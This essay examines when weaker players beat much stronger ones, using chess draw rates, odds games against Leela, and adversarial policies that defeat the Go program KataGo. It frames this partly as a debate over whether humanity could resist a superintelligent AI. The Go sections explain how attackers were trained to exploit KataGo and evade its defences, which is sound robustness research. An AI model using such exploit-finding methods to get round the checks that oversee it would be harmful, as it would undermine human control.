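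The draw rate doesn't always rise with playing strength. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) describes games that Stockfish, the leading chess engine, played against itself at deliberately reduced strengths. In about 600 games at each setting, the draw rate was 19% at a nominal rating of 1320, 13% at 2000 and 24% at 2500. Incentives also affect the draw rate. Qi found unusually few draws in a set of recent games between players rated above 2700, and attributes this partly to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

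White's advantage also seems to disappear as play gets closer to perfect. In AlphaZero's games against itself, White scored 54.1% during training, 51.8% with one second per move, and 50.8% with one minute per move. The first move was worth about 29, 13 and 6 rating points respectively. The contest formula kept the role advantage fixed as the players improved, which is wrong for chess. How quickly the advantage shrinks depends on the rules, though. In "Torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from any square, White still scored 54% with one minute per move.

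### More draws do not always mean a smaller gap

A higher draw rate can come from fewer wins for the stronger player or from fewer upsets, and only the first makes the gap matter less. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's pre-pandemic estimates include a clear example of the second. When White had a 200-point lead and the two ratings averaged 1700, White won 60% of games and lost 19%. At an average of 2300, White won 62% and lost 11%. Draws were more common at the higher level, but the stronger player also scored better with the same lead.

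After 2020, by contrast, the draw rate in slow tournament games rose from about 24% to 28%. When two players' ratings averaged 2000 and differed by 200 points, the higher-rated player's chance of winning fell by 5.2 percentage points, and nearly all of those lost wins became draws. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think the most likely cause is Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020 that was much stronger than its predecessor and let players at every level prepare better. But they couldn't observe who used it. And among pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic, the stronger player's expected score barely changed.

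Correspondence chess gives a better idea of what happens near a performance ceiling. Players have days to think about each move and use engines. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws. In the world championship finals, the draw rate rose from 75% in the 25th final to 93% in the 30th, according to results listed by the American correspondence league CCLA. It was only 88% in the 32nd, but one player lost 13 of his 16 games there. At most four of the 120 games among the other 16 finalists had a winner.

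The winner of that final writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he won the title with two more wins than losses and "considerable fortune". Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship, long before strong engines existed, with twelve more wins than losses. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The unfinished games may be those in which a player still has winning chances, so the final share of draws could be a little below 100%.

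These players probably still differ in skill, but this hardly affects the results. With an engine to check every move, even the weakest serious finalist rarely makes a mistake large enough to lose the game.

### Why engine tournaments use unbalanced openings

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) seems at first to contradict this. In four of the five finals that Stockfish won in 2018 and 2019, between 78 and 81 of the 100 games were draws. In the final that ended in April 2026, only 36 games were draws, and Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer engine, by 41 wins to 23, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

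The organisers choose the openings the chess engines play, and each opening gives one colour a comfortable advantage. According to an article on the website of the African Chess Confederation, the engines had become so good that only openings heavily biased towards one side could separate them. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose a different line. In that final, 47% of the games were draws.

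The aim is to find positions close to the border between a draw and a forced win, where a slightly better engine may win with the favored side and draw with the other. If the advantage is too small, both games end in draws, and if it is too large, the opening is "busted" and each engine wins with the favored side. In either case, we can't tell from the match score which engine is better.

The organisers deliberately create a large role advantage, and the gap between the two best engines is often too small to overcome it. Stockfish's 59–41 score against Reckless corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points, but it still lost 23 games. Winning both games of a pair appears to be rare. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish did so against the engine Leela in the 2025 final only because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably due to a software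 fault.

### Games the first player can always win

After a busted opening in chess, which side a player has decides the result if both play correctly. In some games, this is true from the first move.

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. Starting in a column next to the middle leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, and starting further out lets the second player force a win. The first player therefore has the largest advantage a role can give, but a beginner can lose it with a single disc.

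Hex is played on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. The mathematician John Nash proved in the late 1940s that the first player can always win, using an argument that needs no analysis of actual positions:

1. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player. So one of the two players must have a strategy that always wins.
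2. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's winning strategy from there.
3. An extra stone of your own never hurts in Hex. If the strategy ever calls for the cell where the ignored stone already lies, the first player can place another stone anywhere and carry on.
4. The first player would then win as well, which is impossible, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player.

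The proof doesn't identify the winning moves, so someone who knows nothing else about Hex will still lose to an expert who moves second. But between two perfect players, the one who moves first always wins, and no amount of extra intelligence would help the other. To offset this advantage, Hex players often let the second player swap sides after the first move, which gives the first player a reason to choose a balanced one.

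### How often the weaker side has to go wrong

To quantify the effect of mistakes in these games, suppose the stronger player plays perfectly and the weaker player makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of their games.

In a game that is a draw with correct play, such as checkers, suppose the weaker player makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of games. The stronger player wins those games and draws the rest, for an expected score of (1 + p)/2. A 90% score therefore requires the weaker player to make a losing mistake in 80% of games, and a 99% score requires 98%. If p is 2%, as the draw rate in correspondence chess suggests, a perfect player would score 51% however much more intelligent it is, which is a lead of about 7 rating points.

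The condition is stricter if the weaker player has a forced win, as the first player does in Connect Four. The perfect player then scores nothing unless the weaker one makes a mistake that gives up the win. The perfect player is the favourite only if this happens in more than half of the games, and is almost sure to win only if it happens in nearly all of them.

Estimating p is hard because it depends on the opponent. Wilson distinguishes random mistakes from mistakes under pressure, and notes that even players rated above 2700 make mistakes under pressure from Carlsen. A player much stronger than today's engines might steer correspondence players into positions where they lose more than 2% of their games, so the 7-point figure could be too low. But greater strength only helps while the opponent can still be led into mistakes. In noughts and crosses, the best possible player does no better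 against a child who has memorised the right replies than another child who has memorised them would.

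## Chess in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces

When both sides have the same pieces, one serious mistake can be enough to lose. A player who starts with extra material can make a few mistakes and still win, so a stronger opponent has to provoke more of them. Chess players have long made games between unequal opponents interesting by having the stronger player start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, which is called giving odds. If two players score equally when the stronger one gives knight odds, the knight is worth the rating gap between them.

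### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find out how much material an ordinary player needs to beat a superhuman engine. titotal has a rating of about 1100 on FIDE's scale, and the opponent was Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. The results with unequal pieces were:

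| Stockfish plays without | titotal's win rate | Rating that would do as well with equal pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | about 3549 |
| The queen | about 90% | about 3900 |

These estimates put the rook's value to titotal at about 1,650 rating points and the queen's at about 2,800. The samples are small. titotal played ten games with the extra queen, four with the extra bishops, and around 50 with the extra rook, winning one of the rook games. titotal also played a few games with only an extra knight and lost them all.

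The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. In the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full army has 39 points and an army without its queen has 30. Once all the knights and bishops have been exchanged, the score is 27 to 18, and the advantage has grown from 30% to 50%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helps much less at first because it usually sits in a corner until late in the game. During the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and had lost most of the advantage by the time the rook came into play.

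titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In Miles's view there is little point in discussing the details of such a fight, because the weaker side can't expect to win. titotal replies that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, with an extra queen. However intelligent the opponent, there is some shortage of resources that it can't overcome. titotal doesn't claim to know how large that shortage would be in a war, and thinks it would have to be far more than 30%, since generals have won battles against much larger armies.

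However, the experiment only measures how well Stockfish plays without a queen, and a different player of the same strength might do much better. Stockfish looks for the best move against the best replies. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses against the best replies, so its search does little to favor the move that someone rated 1100 is most likely to answer badly. Nobody had trained it for such positions either. titotal noticed part of the problem and suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than the engine without a rook, by setting traps that a particular opponent would miss.

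### What changed when people trained an engine to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Around the start of 2024, its volunteers began running versions on the chess site Lichess that start with fewer pieces than their opponents. The first versions used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker than itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts the early version without a queen at about 1800 on the site's rapid scale, on which titotal was rated 1600. That 200-point gap implies that titotal would score about 24% against it, compared with the 90% titotal scored against Stockfish with the same handicap. The contempt setting had apparently removed most of the advantage that the missing queen gave a player like titotal.

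Grandmasters could still win easily with a smaller advantage. In March 2024 David Navara, playing with an extra knight, won six games, drew two and lost two. Over the rest of that year, volunteers trained networks specifically for odds games, and in December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, drew seven and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also gives separate results for the fastest games, with three minutes plus two seconds per move for each player, in which Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%. That is a shift of about 430 rating points in the engine's favour in nine months, although it is based on only 16 games against two different people.

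Slower games gave a similar result. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match between Leela and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move. Starting without a knight, Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Komodo Dragon had the best earlier results by an engine under those conditions, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three matches against grandmasters.

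In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played three matches against different versions of Leela. He drew the first, in which he had an extra queen and very little time. With an extra knight and three minutes plus two seconds per move, he won one game, drew two and lost 13. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes these versions and runs them on his home computers, points out that other elite players had done worse. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

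Nakamura then played 14 games at the same speed with an extra rook, moving first in eight of them. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but he won only two games, drew five and lost seven.

Even an extra queen wasn't always enough in fast games. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes a post in which Kaufman reports that Jaan Ehlvest won one game and lost three with an extra queen and three minutes on the clock. Ehlvest was the world number five about 35 years ago and is still a strong grandmaster at 63. He thought he lost mainly because he moved faster than he needed to.

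In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. With three minutes per player, Leela scored more than 86% against strong opponents in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters, the next title down, tried at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize. He beat Leela 20 to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to an even score, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

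Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March, in which Leela plays without either knight. He considers this a slightly larger handicap, but expected that winning would probably again take a player of about Xiong's level. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master who had scored only around 30% in the first challenge, had just beaten this version convincingly in test games with an extra second per move.

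Most of these results come from the people who build the odds versions, and many of the games were casual. Nakamura, for example, was talking to an audience while he played. But Lichess hosts the games publicly, and the pattern is too consistent across dozens of grandmasters for distraction to explain much of it.

### A rook down at tournament speed

In a stricter test on 29 November 2025, nineteen players met at a chess club in Jerusalem and played Leela over the internet, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the organisers could check that nobody used an engine. Seventeen players, rated from 1900 to 2463, played 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, while playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

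The opponents' average rating was 2166, so this score gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, the rating of a player expected to score that well. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* notes that 12 of the 17 opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and were probably stronger than their ratings. Against titled players, Leela's performance rating was higher, at 2417. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly for it. Weaker players tended to accept the draw, while stronger ones played on.

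Almost any strong player would regard an extra rook as a forced win with correct play. If that is right, the humans started all 31 games in a winning position, but failed to win 26 of the games (84%) and lost 58%. The elite correspondence players in the previous section, who check their moves with engines, lose only about 2% of their games. Leela's success without a rook therefore depends on masters playing much worse than the position allows.

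Lichess gives each player an accuracy score out of 100, based on how much each move worsens the position according to Stockfish. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The 97% figure is only partial evidence that winning required near-perfect play, because someone who starts a rook ahead and never lets the advantage slip will nearly always score high. The losses are more informative because they show how few errors it took to lose. Typically Leela reduced its deficit little by little until its opponent made one serious error that brought the game close, and then won as the opponent made a series of smaller errors.

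Each side's success rate also depends on whether it has to win or only has to avoid losing. Leela succeeded in 58% of the games if it counts as an attacker that has to win, and in 84% if it counts as a defender that only has to avoid losing. The humans won 16% of the games and avoided defeat in 42%. Some players presumably took a draw when they might otherwise have tried to win, because they could earn money for a draw. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge also found draws fairly easy to get, but draws alone couldn't win them the prize.

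Restrepo, a keen amateur, played Leela with an extra rook and three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He drew five of 14 games and lost the other nine. In two of the draws he only defended, blocking the position with his pawns and then moving his king back and forth between the same two squares for dozens of moves. Leela moved its own pieces around but never broke through.

### Searching for moves that people answer badly

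Leela's results improved because its developers gave it a model of a fallible opponent, first in the network, which judges positions and suggests moves, and later in the search, which looks ahead.

To train the network, the developers generated games in which one player always starts with a piece missing and the other is always a network trained on human games. A typical training run uses between 100,000 and 500,000 such games, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The new network learns how to play a piece down and which replies a human is likely to choose. Kaufman's tests suggest that the imitation of human play is good enough for this purpose, because the odds versions do about as well against a 2500-rated human as against a human-like program of the same strength.

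The search needed a different change. Leela builds a tree of possible continuations one position, or node, at a time, and keeps returning to the moves that have turned out best so far for each side. Early on, it examines several of the opponent's replies, but after thousands of nodes it has usually found the best one and examines little else. This is sensible against an equal opponent, but it makes the engine reject any trap that has an answer, even one that no human would find in three minutes.

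*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a simple remedy. For the opponent's moves, the search runs normally until it has visited a position a small number of times. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply and picks later replies at random in those proportions. For Leela's own moves, the search continues as usual. The simulated opponent therefore never gets better at finding replies, however long Leela calculates.

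Suppose Leela is losing and is choosing between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 10% chance of saving the game. A trap wins if the opponent makes the natural reply and loses if they find the only correct one. An ordinary search soon finds the correct reply and scores the trap near zero, so Leela plays the quiet move. If the brief early search gave the natural reply 40% of its visits, search-contempt still scores the trap as a 40% chance of winning, so Leela plays the trap.

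Joshi tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, searching 25 times as many nodes made the engine worse because it played more like a normal top engine, which is good at finding the objectively best move but not at winning from a lost position. With search-contempt, the extra calculation helped because the engine used it to exploit the same weak opponent more thoroughly. Leela's developers added the method in February 2025, and Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online.

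As a result, Leela avoids exchanges, sometimes by retreating a piece to a clearly worse square, and chooses odd pawn structures that few people have experience with. Kaufman's reason for avoiding exchanges is that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The same arithmetic supports titotal's strategy of exchanging pieces when ahead. Kaufman thinks avoiding exchanges helps against engines too, though some of the other tricks probably work best against humans.

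*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the approach to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't lose in the long run, but can't profit from a predictable opponent. Someone who notices that the opponent favours rock can start playing paper, but then becomes vulnerable to scissors. Similarly, an opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish its retreats. Leela also blunders if its search models the opponent as too weak, so the developers have made newer versions spend part of their calculation on an ordinary search.

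### Why extra time helps the human

The odds versions of Leela usually search a fixed number of nodes and move almost at once, so a longer time control mostly benefits the human. Most of the tactics that decided the games in Jerusalem were ones a master can usually spot with enough time. But Leela's moves keep creating new problems, and even with 90 minutes the players eventually missed something or ran short of time.

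Kaufman estimates the effect of slower play by comparing Leela's rook-odds results at two speeds. In blitz, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds per move, Leela had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost nine against top-50 grandmasters since February 2025. Its opponents' average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909. In the slower games in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2321, nearly 600 points lower. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better at tournament speed than in blitz, so Kaufman concludes that giving odds widens the difference.

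The first 500 points of this estimate seem well supported, but the other 100 may not be real. Leela's performance in Jerusalem was better against stronger players, and the grandmasters in the blitz sample were far stronger than anyone there. Using only the titled players in Jerusalem reduces the difference to about 490 points.

Much smaller changes in time also had a visible effect. Leela's performance in the queen-for-knight challenge was over 100 points lower after Kaufman added one second per move. People took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so in a typical win the extra second per move added more than a minute to the original three minutes. Some of the drop must be due to practice, because most players tried the faster games first.

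The chess programmer Christopher Whittington doubts that fast games prove anything, because people make too many silly errors in them. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), Kaufman agrees that longer games with smaller handicaps would be more interesting, but says that titled players are hard to recruit for them and that cheating is harder to detect. He also suggests that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus a second per move plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour. On this view, a blitz result is evidence about the gap in capability between the engine and a hurried grandmaster, which is smaller than the players' titles suggest.

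Another participant in the discussion says that an engine can't win or even draw from such a position unless the human blunders. Kaufman says that Leela does usually need a fairly obvious blunder when it starts without a queen, but that with smaller handicaps it often wins by outplaying the human over many moves. In either case, the human makes fewer errors with more time to think.

More time can also make up for a smaller material advantage. Kaufman thinks an appropriate match for Nakamura would be three minutes plus two seconds per move with an extra rook. With only an extra knight, he suggests ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

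### The price of a piece and how fast it fell

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that, at tournament speed, a player rated about 2400 should score 50% against Leela when it starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 should score 50% when it starts without a knight. The knight estimate is less certain because Leela played only two knight-odds games at the event and won both. If a top engine with all its pieces is rated roughly 3500, a rook is worth about 1,100 rating points and a knight about 900. Both figures are rough, since engines and people no longer play enough games on equal terms to connect their rating scales reliably. Even so, a single missing piece matters over 20 times as much as White's usual advantage of 40 points or less.

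Colour matters a little more when the forces are unequal. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that switching colours in odds games changes the results by about 100 rating points, and that each additional point of material changes them by about 70. Going from knight odds to queen odds, a difference of six points of material, would then lower Leela's results by about 420 rating points, roughly four times the effect of switching colours.

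The extra material seems to be worth more at tournament speed, presumably because a human with time to think is better at turning it into a win. Kaufman guesses that the stronger side, playing without both knights, would be evenly matched with an opponent rated about 2000, compared with 2600 when it gives up one knight. That is 200 rating points for each point of material, although the guess relies partly on discounting the results of underrated children.

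The conventional piece values are also misleading at the start of a game. Kaufman now values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, where the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1. These values fit titotal's results better than the conventional ones do. Against an opponent missing two bishops, titotal won half the games, compared with 2% against an opponent missing a rook. Two bishops are worth three points more than a rook on Kaufman's scale, but only one point more on the conventional scale.

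A piece is also worth more to a good player than to a bad one, because a good player is better able to keep it. In an older comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman put a knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master. Kaufman, rated about 2400, could start without a knight against students rated about 1800, which makes it worth about 600. Between average eight-year-olds he thought it was worth perhaps 50, because both sides will soon lose more than a knight by accident. Tyre guessed that the exchange rate between intelligence and drones changes with the level of intelligence, and in chess the exchange rate between skill and pieces clearly does.

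This makes titotal's figure of 1,650 points for a rook look even more like a result of Stockfish's unsuitable methods. Titotal, rated 1100, should have benefited less from the extra rook than the masters in Jerusalem, for whom it was worth about 1,100 points. An engine that modelled its opponent would probably have won far more of the games against titotal.

Engines quickly got better at playing with fewer pieces once people worked on the problem. The knight-odds results against Navara and Liang suggest an improvement of roughly 400 rating points in 2024, and search-contempt added about 150 early in 2025. In early 2024 the version that starts without a queen was a reasonable match for a club player. By December 2025 a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with it in blitz. Most of these gains came from methods designed for unequal games, and Joshi's experiment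 shows that a better ordinary search can worsen an engine's results in such games. An engine's rating with equal pieces is therefore a poor guide to how large a material handicap it can overcome.

An extra queen is still enough for a good player to win, given time. Kaufman, who is 78, writes that he generally loses to the version that starts without a queen in blitz, but generally wins when he has somewhat longer. He wrote this before trying a new network, which gained about 50 points in tests against other programs. The rook-odds network hadn't improved for a year, but the search had, and he expected the odds versions to keep improving much faster than engines do in ordinary chess.

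## Go programs beaten by much weaker players

Leela makes up for a missing piece by choosing moves that a weaker opponent tends to answer badly. A weak player can use the same method against a much stronger one. An adversarial policy is a way of playing found by searching for one opponent's errors, and it need not be strong in general. The best-studied examples beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human.

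In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Like Leela, KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

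### Training an attacker against a fixed opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacker in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) was a new network that played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It knew nothing about Go at first, so it started against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

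A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, in positions where the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training used. Once a few lines of code stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of 1,000 games.

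Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker found a more serious weakness and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 rating points. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. No single rating for each player can describe this rock-paper-scissors relationship.

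### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which a human amateur would easily do. But KataGo usually rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

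KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may have learned to count the empty points next to a group with a shortcut that works in over 99.9% of cases. Ring-shaped groups are rare in games between strong players, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that also works for them.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should win almost no games against superhuman programs.

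People did much better once they understood the idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. Other players have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs.

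### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions containing such rings. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits had won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as before, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits.

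In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, for which the developers had raised the share of hand-made training positions to a few tenths of a percent. A newly trained ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Another attacker, which didn't need a ring, won 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developers added positions from both attackers to the training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker that beat the May 2024 network.

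Their second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, they built a new Go program using a transformer, the type of network used in language models. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

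The table shows the results, with computing measured in days of work by one V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Chip-days to train the attacker | Chip-days to train the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 21,681 |
| Same | 10 million | 72% | 2,223 | 21,681 |
| KataGo in May 2024, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
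| Same | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Same | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 563 |

Training the attackers of KataGo took between 9% and 26% as much computing as training KataGo itself. Wang and colleagues had put the first attacker's share at 14% instead of 10% because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training. The transformer program had far less training than KataGo and reached the level of top humans only with a lot of search. Its attacker took more computing in total, but adapting the original attacker to it took only about 410 chip-days. The attack on the transformer counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself.

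The defences helped. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker trained with 5% as much computing as the program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the program had also become worse at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of games to the undefended 2022 version, which puts it about 115 rating points behind.

Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that the offence-defence balance favours attackers. That depends on which computing we count. Most of the computing in the last column went into learning Go, not defence. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, and the program quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against in over 95% of games. Stopping a known attack therefore took little computing, but the next attacker could win with a slightly different ring, which a human would have handled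 in the same way as the last one.

### KataGo since 2024

These results describe networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has become stronger since. By July 2026, its training site listed more than 95 million training games and a larger network from April. That summer the project released a transformer network that, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source reports a test against newly trained attackers. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

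One newer design combines both types of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in 24 games that Wang and colleagues provided. KataGo's earlier defences also did well against old attacks but failed against new ones. I suspect that the current networks are harder to beat with a ring, but that a determined attacker could still do it.

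Without such a trick, even the best human needs a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each of three games against KataGo with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. The Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points after settling large areas early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5, as Kang (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

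Shin needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo, whereas Pelrine could give it nine and still win. They faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, but the advantage from knowing about the ring was clearly larger than the gap in ordinary skill between KataGo and the best human.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's rating summarises how well it does against the opponents it happens to meet, while its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best at exploiting its errors. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against each of 999 opponents and loses every game to one other. If opponents arrive at random, it still wins about 98.9% of its games, so the weakness hardly matters. But an enemy that can choose how to play will copy the one opponent that always wins.

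A rating gap is therefore weak evidence that the stronger side will almost certainly beat an enemy that is looking for its errors. But a program isn't necessarily beatable just because it makes errors that even beginners can see. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a chess position in which White has extra pieces but can't break through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close enough to the draw allowed after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Yet the essay puts Stockfish's rating over 800 points above the human record.

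According to the essay, an AI could defeat humanity without being better than people at everything. Stockfish supports the narrower point that a program can misjudge things people understand and still beat all of them. The same was true of KataGo until someone found the ring attack and people began to win with it.

KataGo's error is easier for an opponent to exploit than Stockfish's. An attacker can bring about a ring in almost every game against KataGo and win by capturing it, whereas blocked positions like this one are rare in chess and lead only to a draw. Stockfish's error can help a weaker player who only needs to avoid losing, much as Restrepo drew two games against Leela by blocking the position. It offers little to a weaker player who has to win, while the ring is useful in both situations.

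Fixing such errors can also reduce a program's average strength. A commenter on the essay explains that changes to Stockfish must pass a test of games against other versions of the program, and that code for recognising blocked positions historically hasn't added enough strength to justify the complexity. An error that ordinary opponents never exploit has almost no effect on the results of that test.

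### Practice against a copy of the enemy

Wang and colleagues' attackers had no access to KataGo's internal settings, but they could run its network on any position and play against a copy as many times as needed. Few real enemies would have that advantage, since a general can't rehearse a war thousands of times against a copy of the opposing commander. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring, so the weakness was hard to find without an automated search.

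Access to the exact opponent mattered less once somebody had found the weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, although the attacking program he learned from had trained only against KataGo. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a public system and use what it learns against a secret one, if the two share the same error. Without further training, the attacking program won only a small share of its games against other programs, which suggests that it also helps to understand why an attack works and adapt it.

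Which side was weaker depends on whether the people behind the attacking program are counted. The program was bad at Go, but they had thousands of chip-days and a good search method. That was about a tenth of the computing behind KataGo, so greater resources don't explain their success. It shows that a side can win by studying one opponent without becoming better at the contest in general. Newer methods may require fewer resources. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that looks for situations in which a program fails, without training an attacker, and defenders could use it too.

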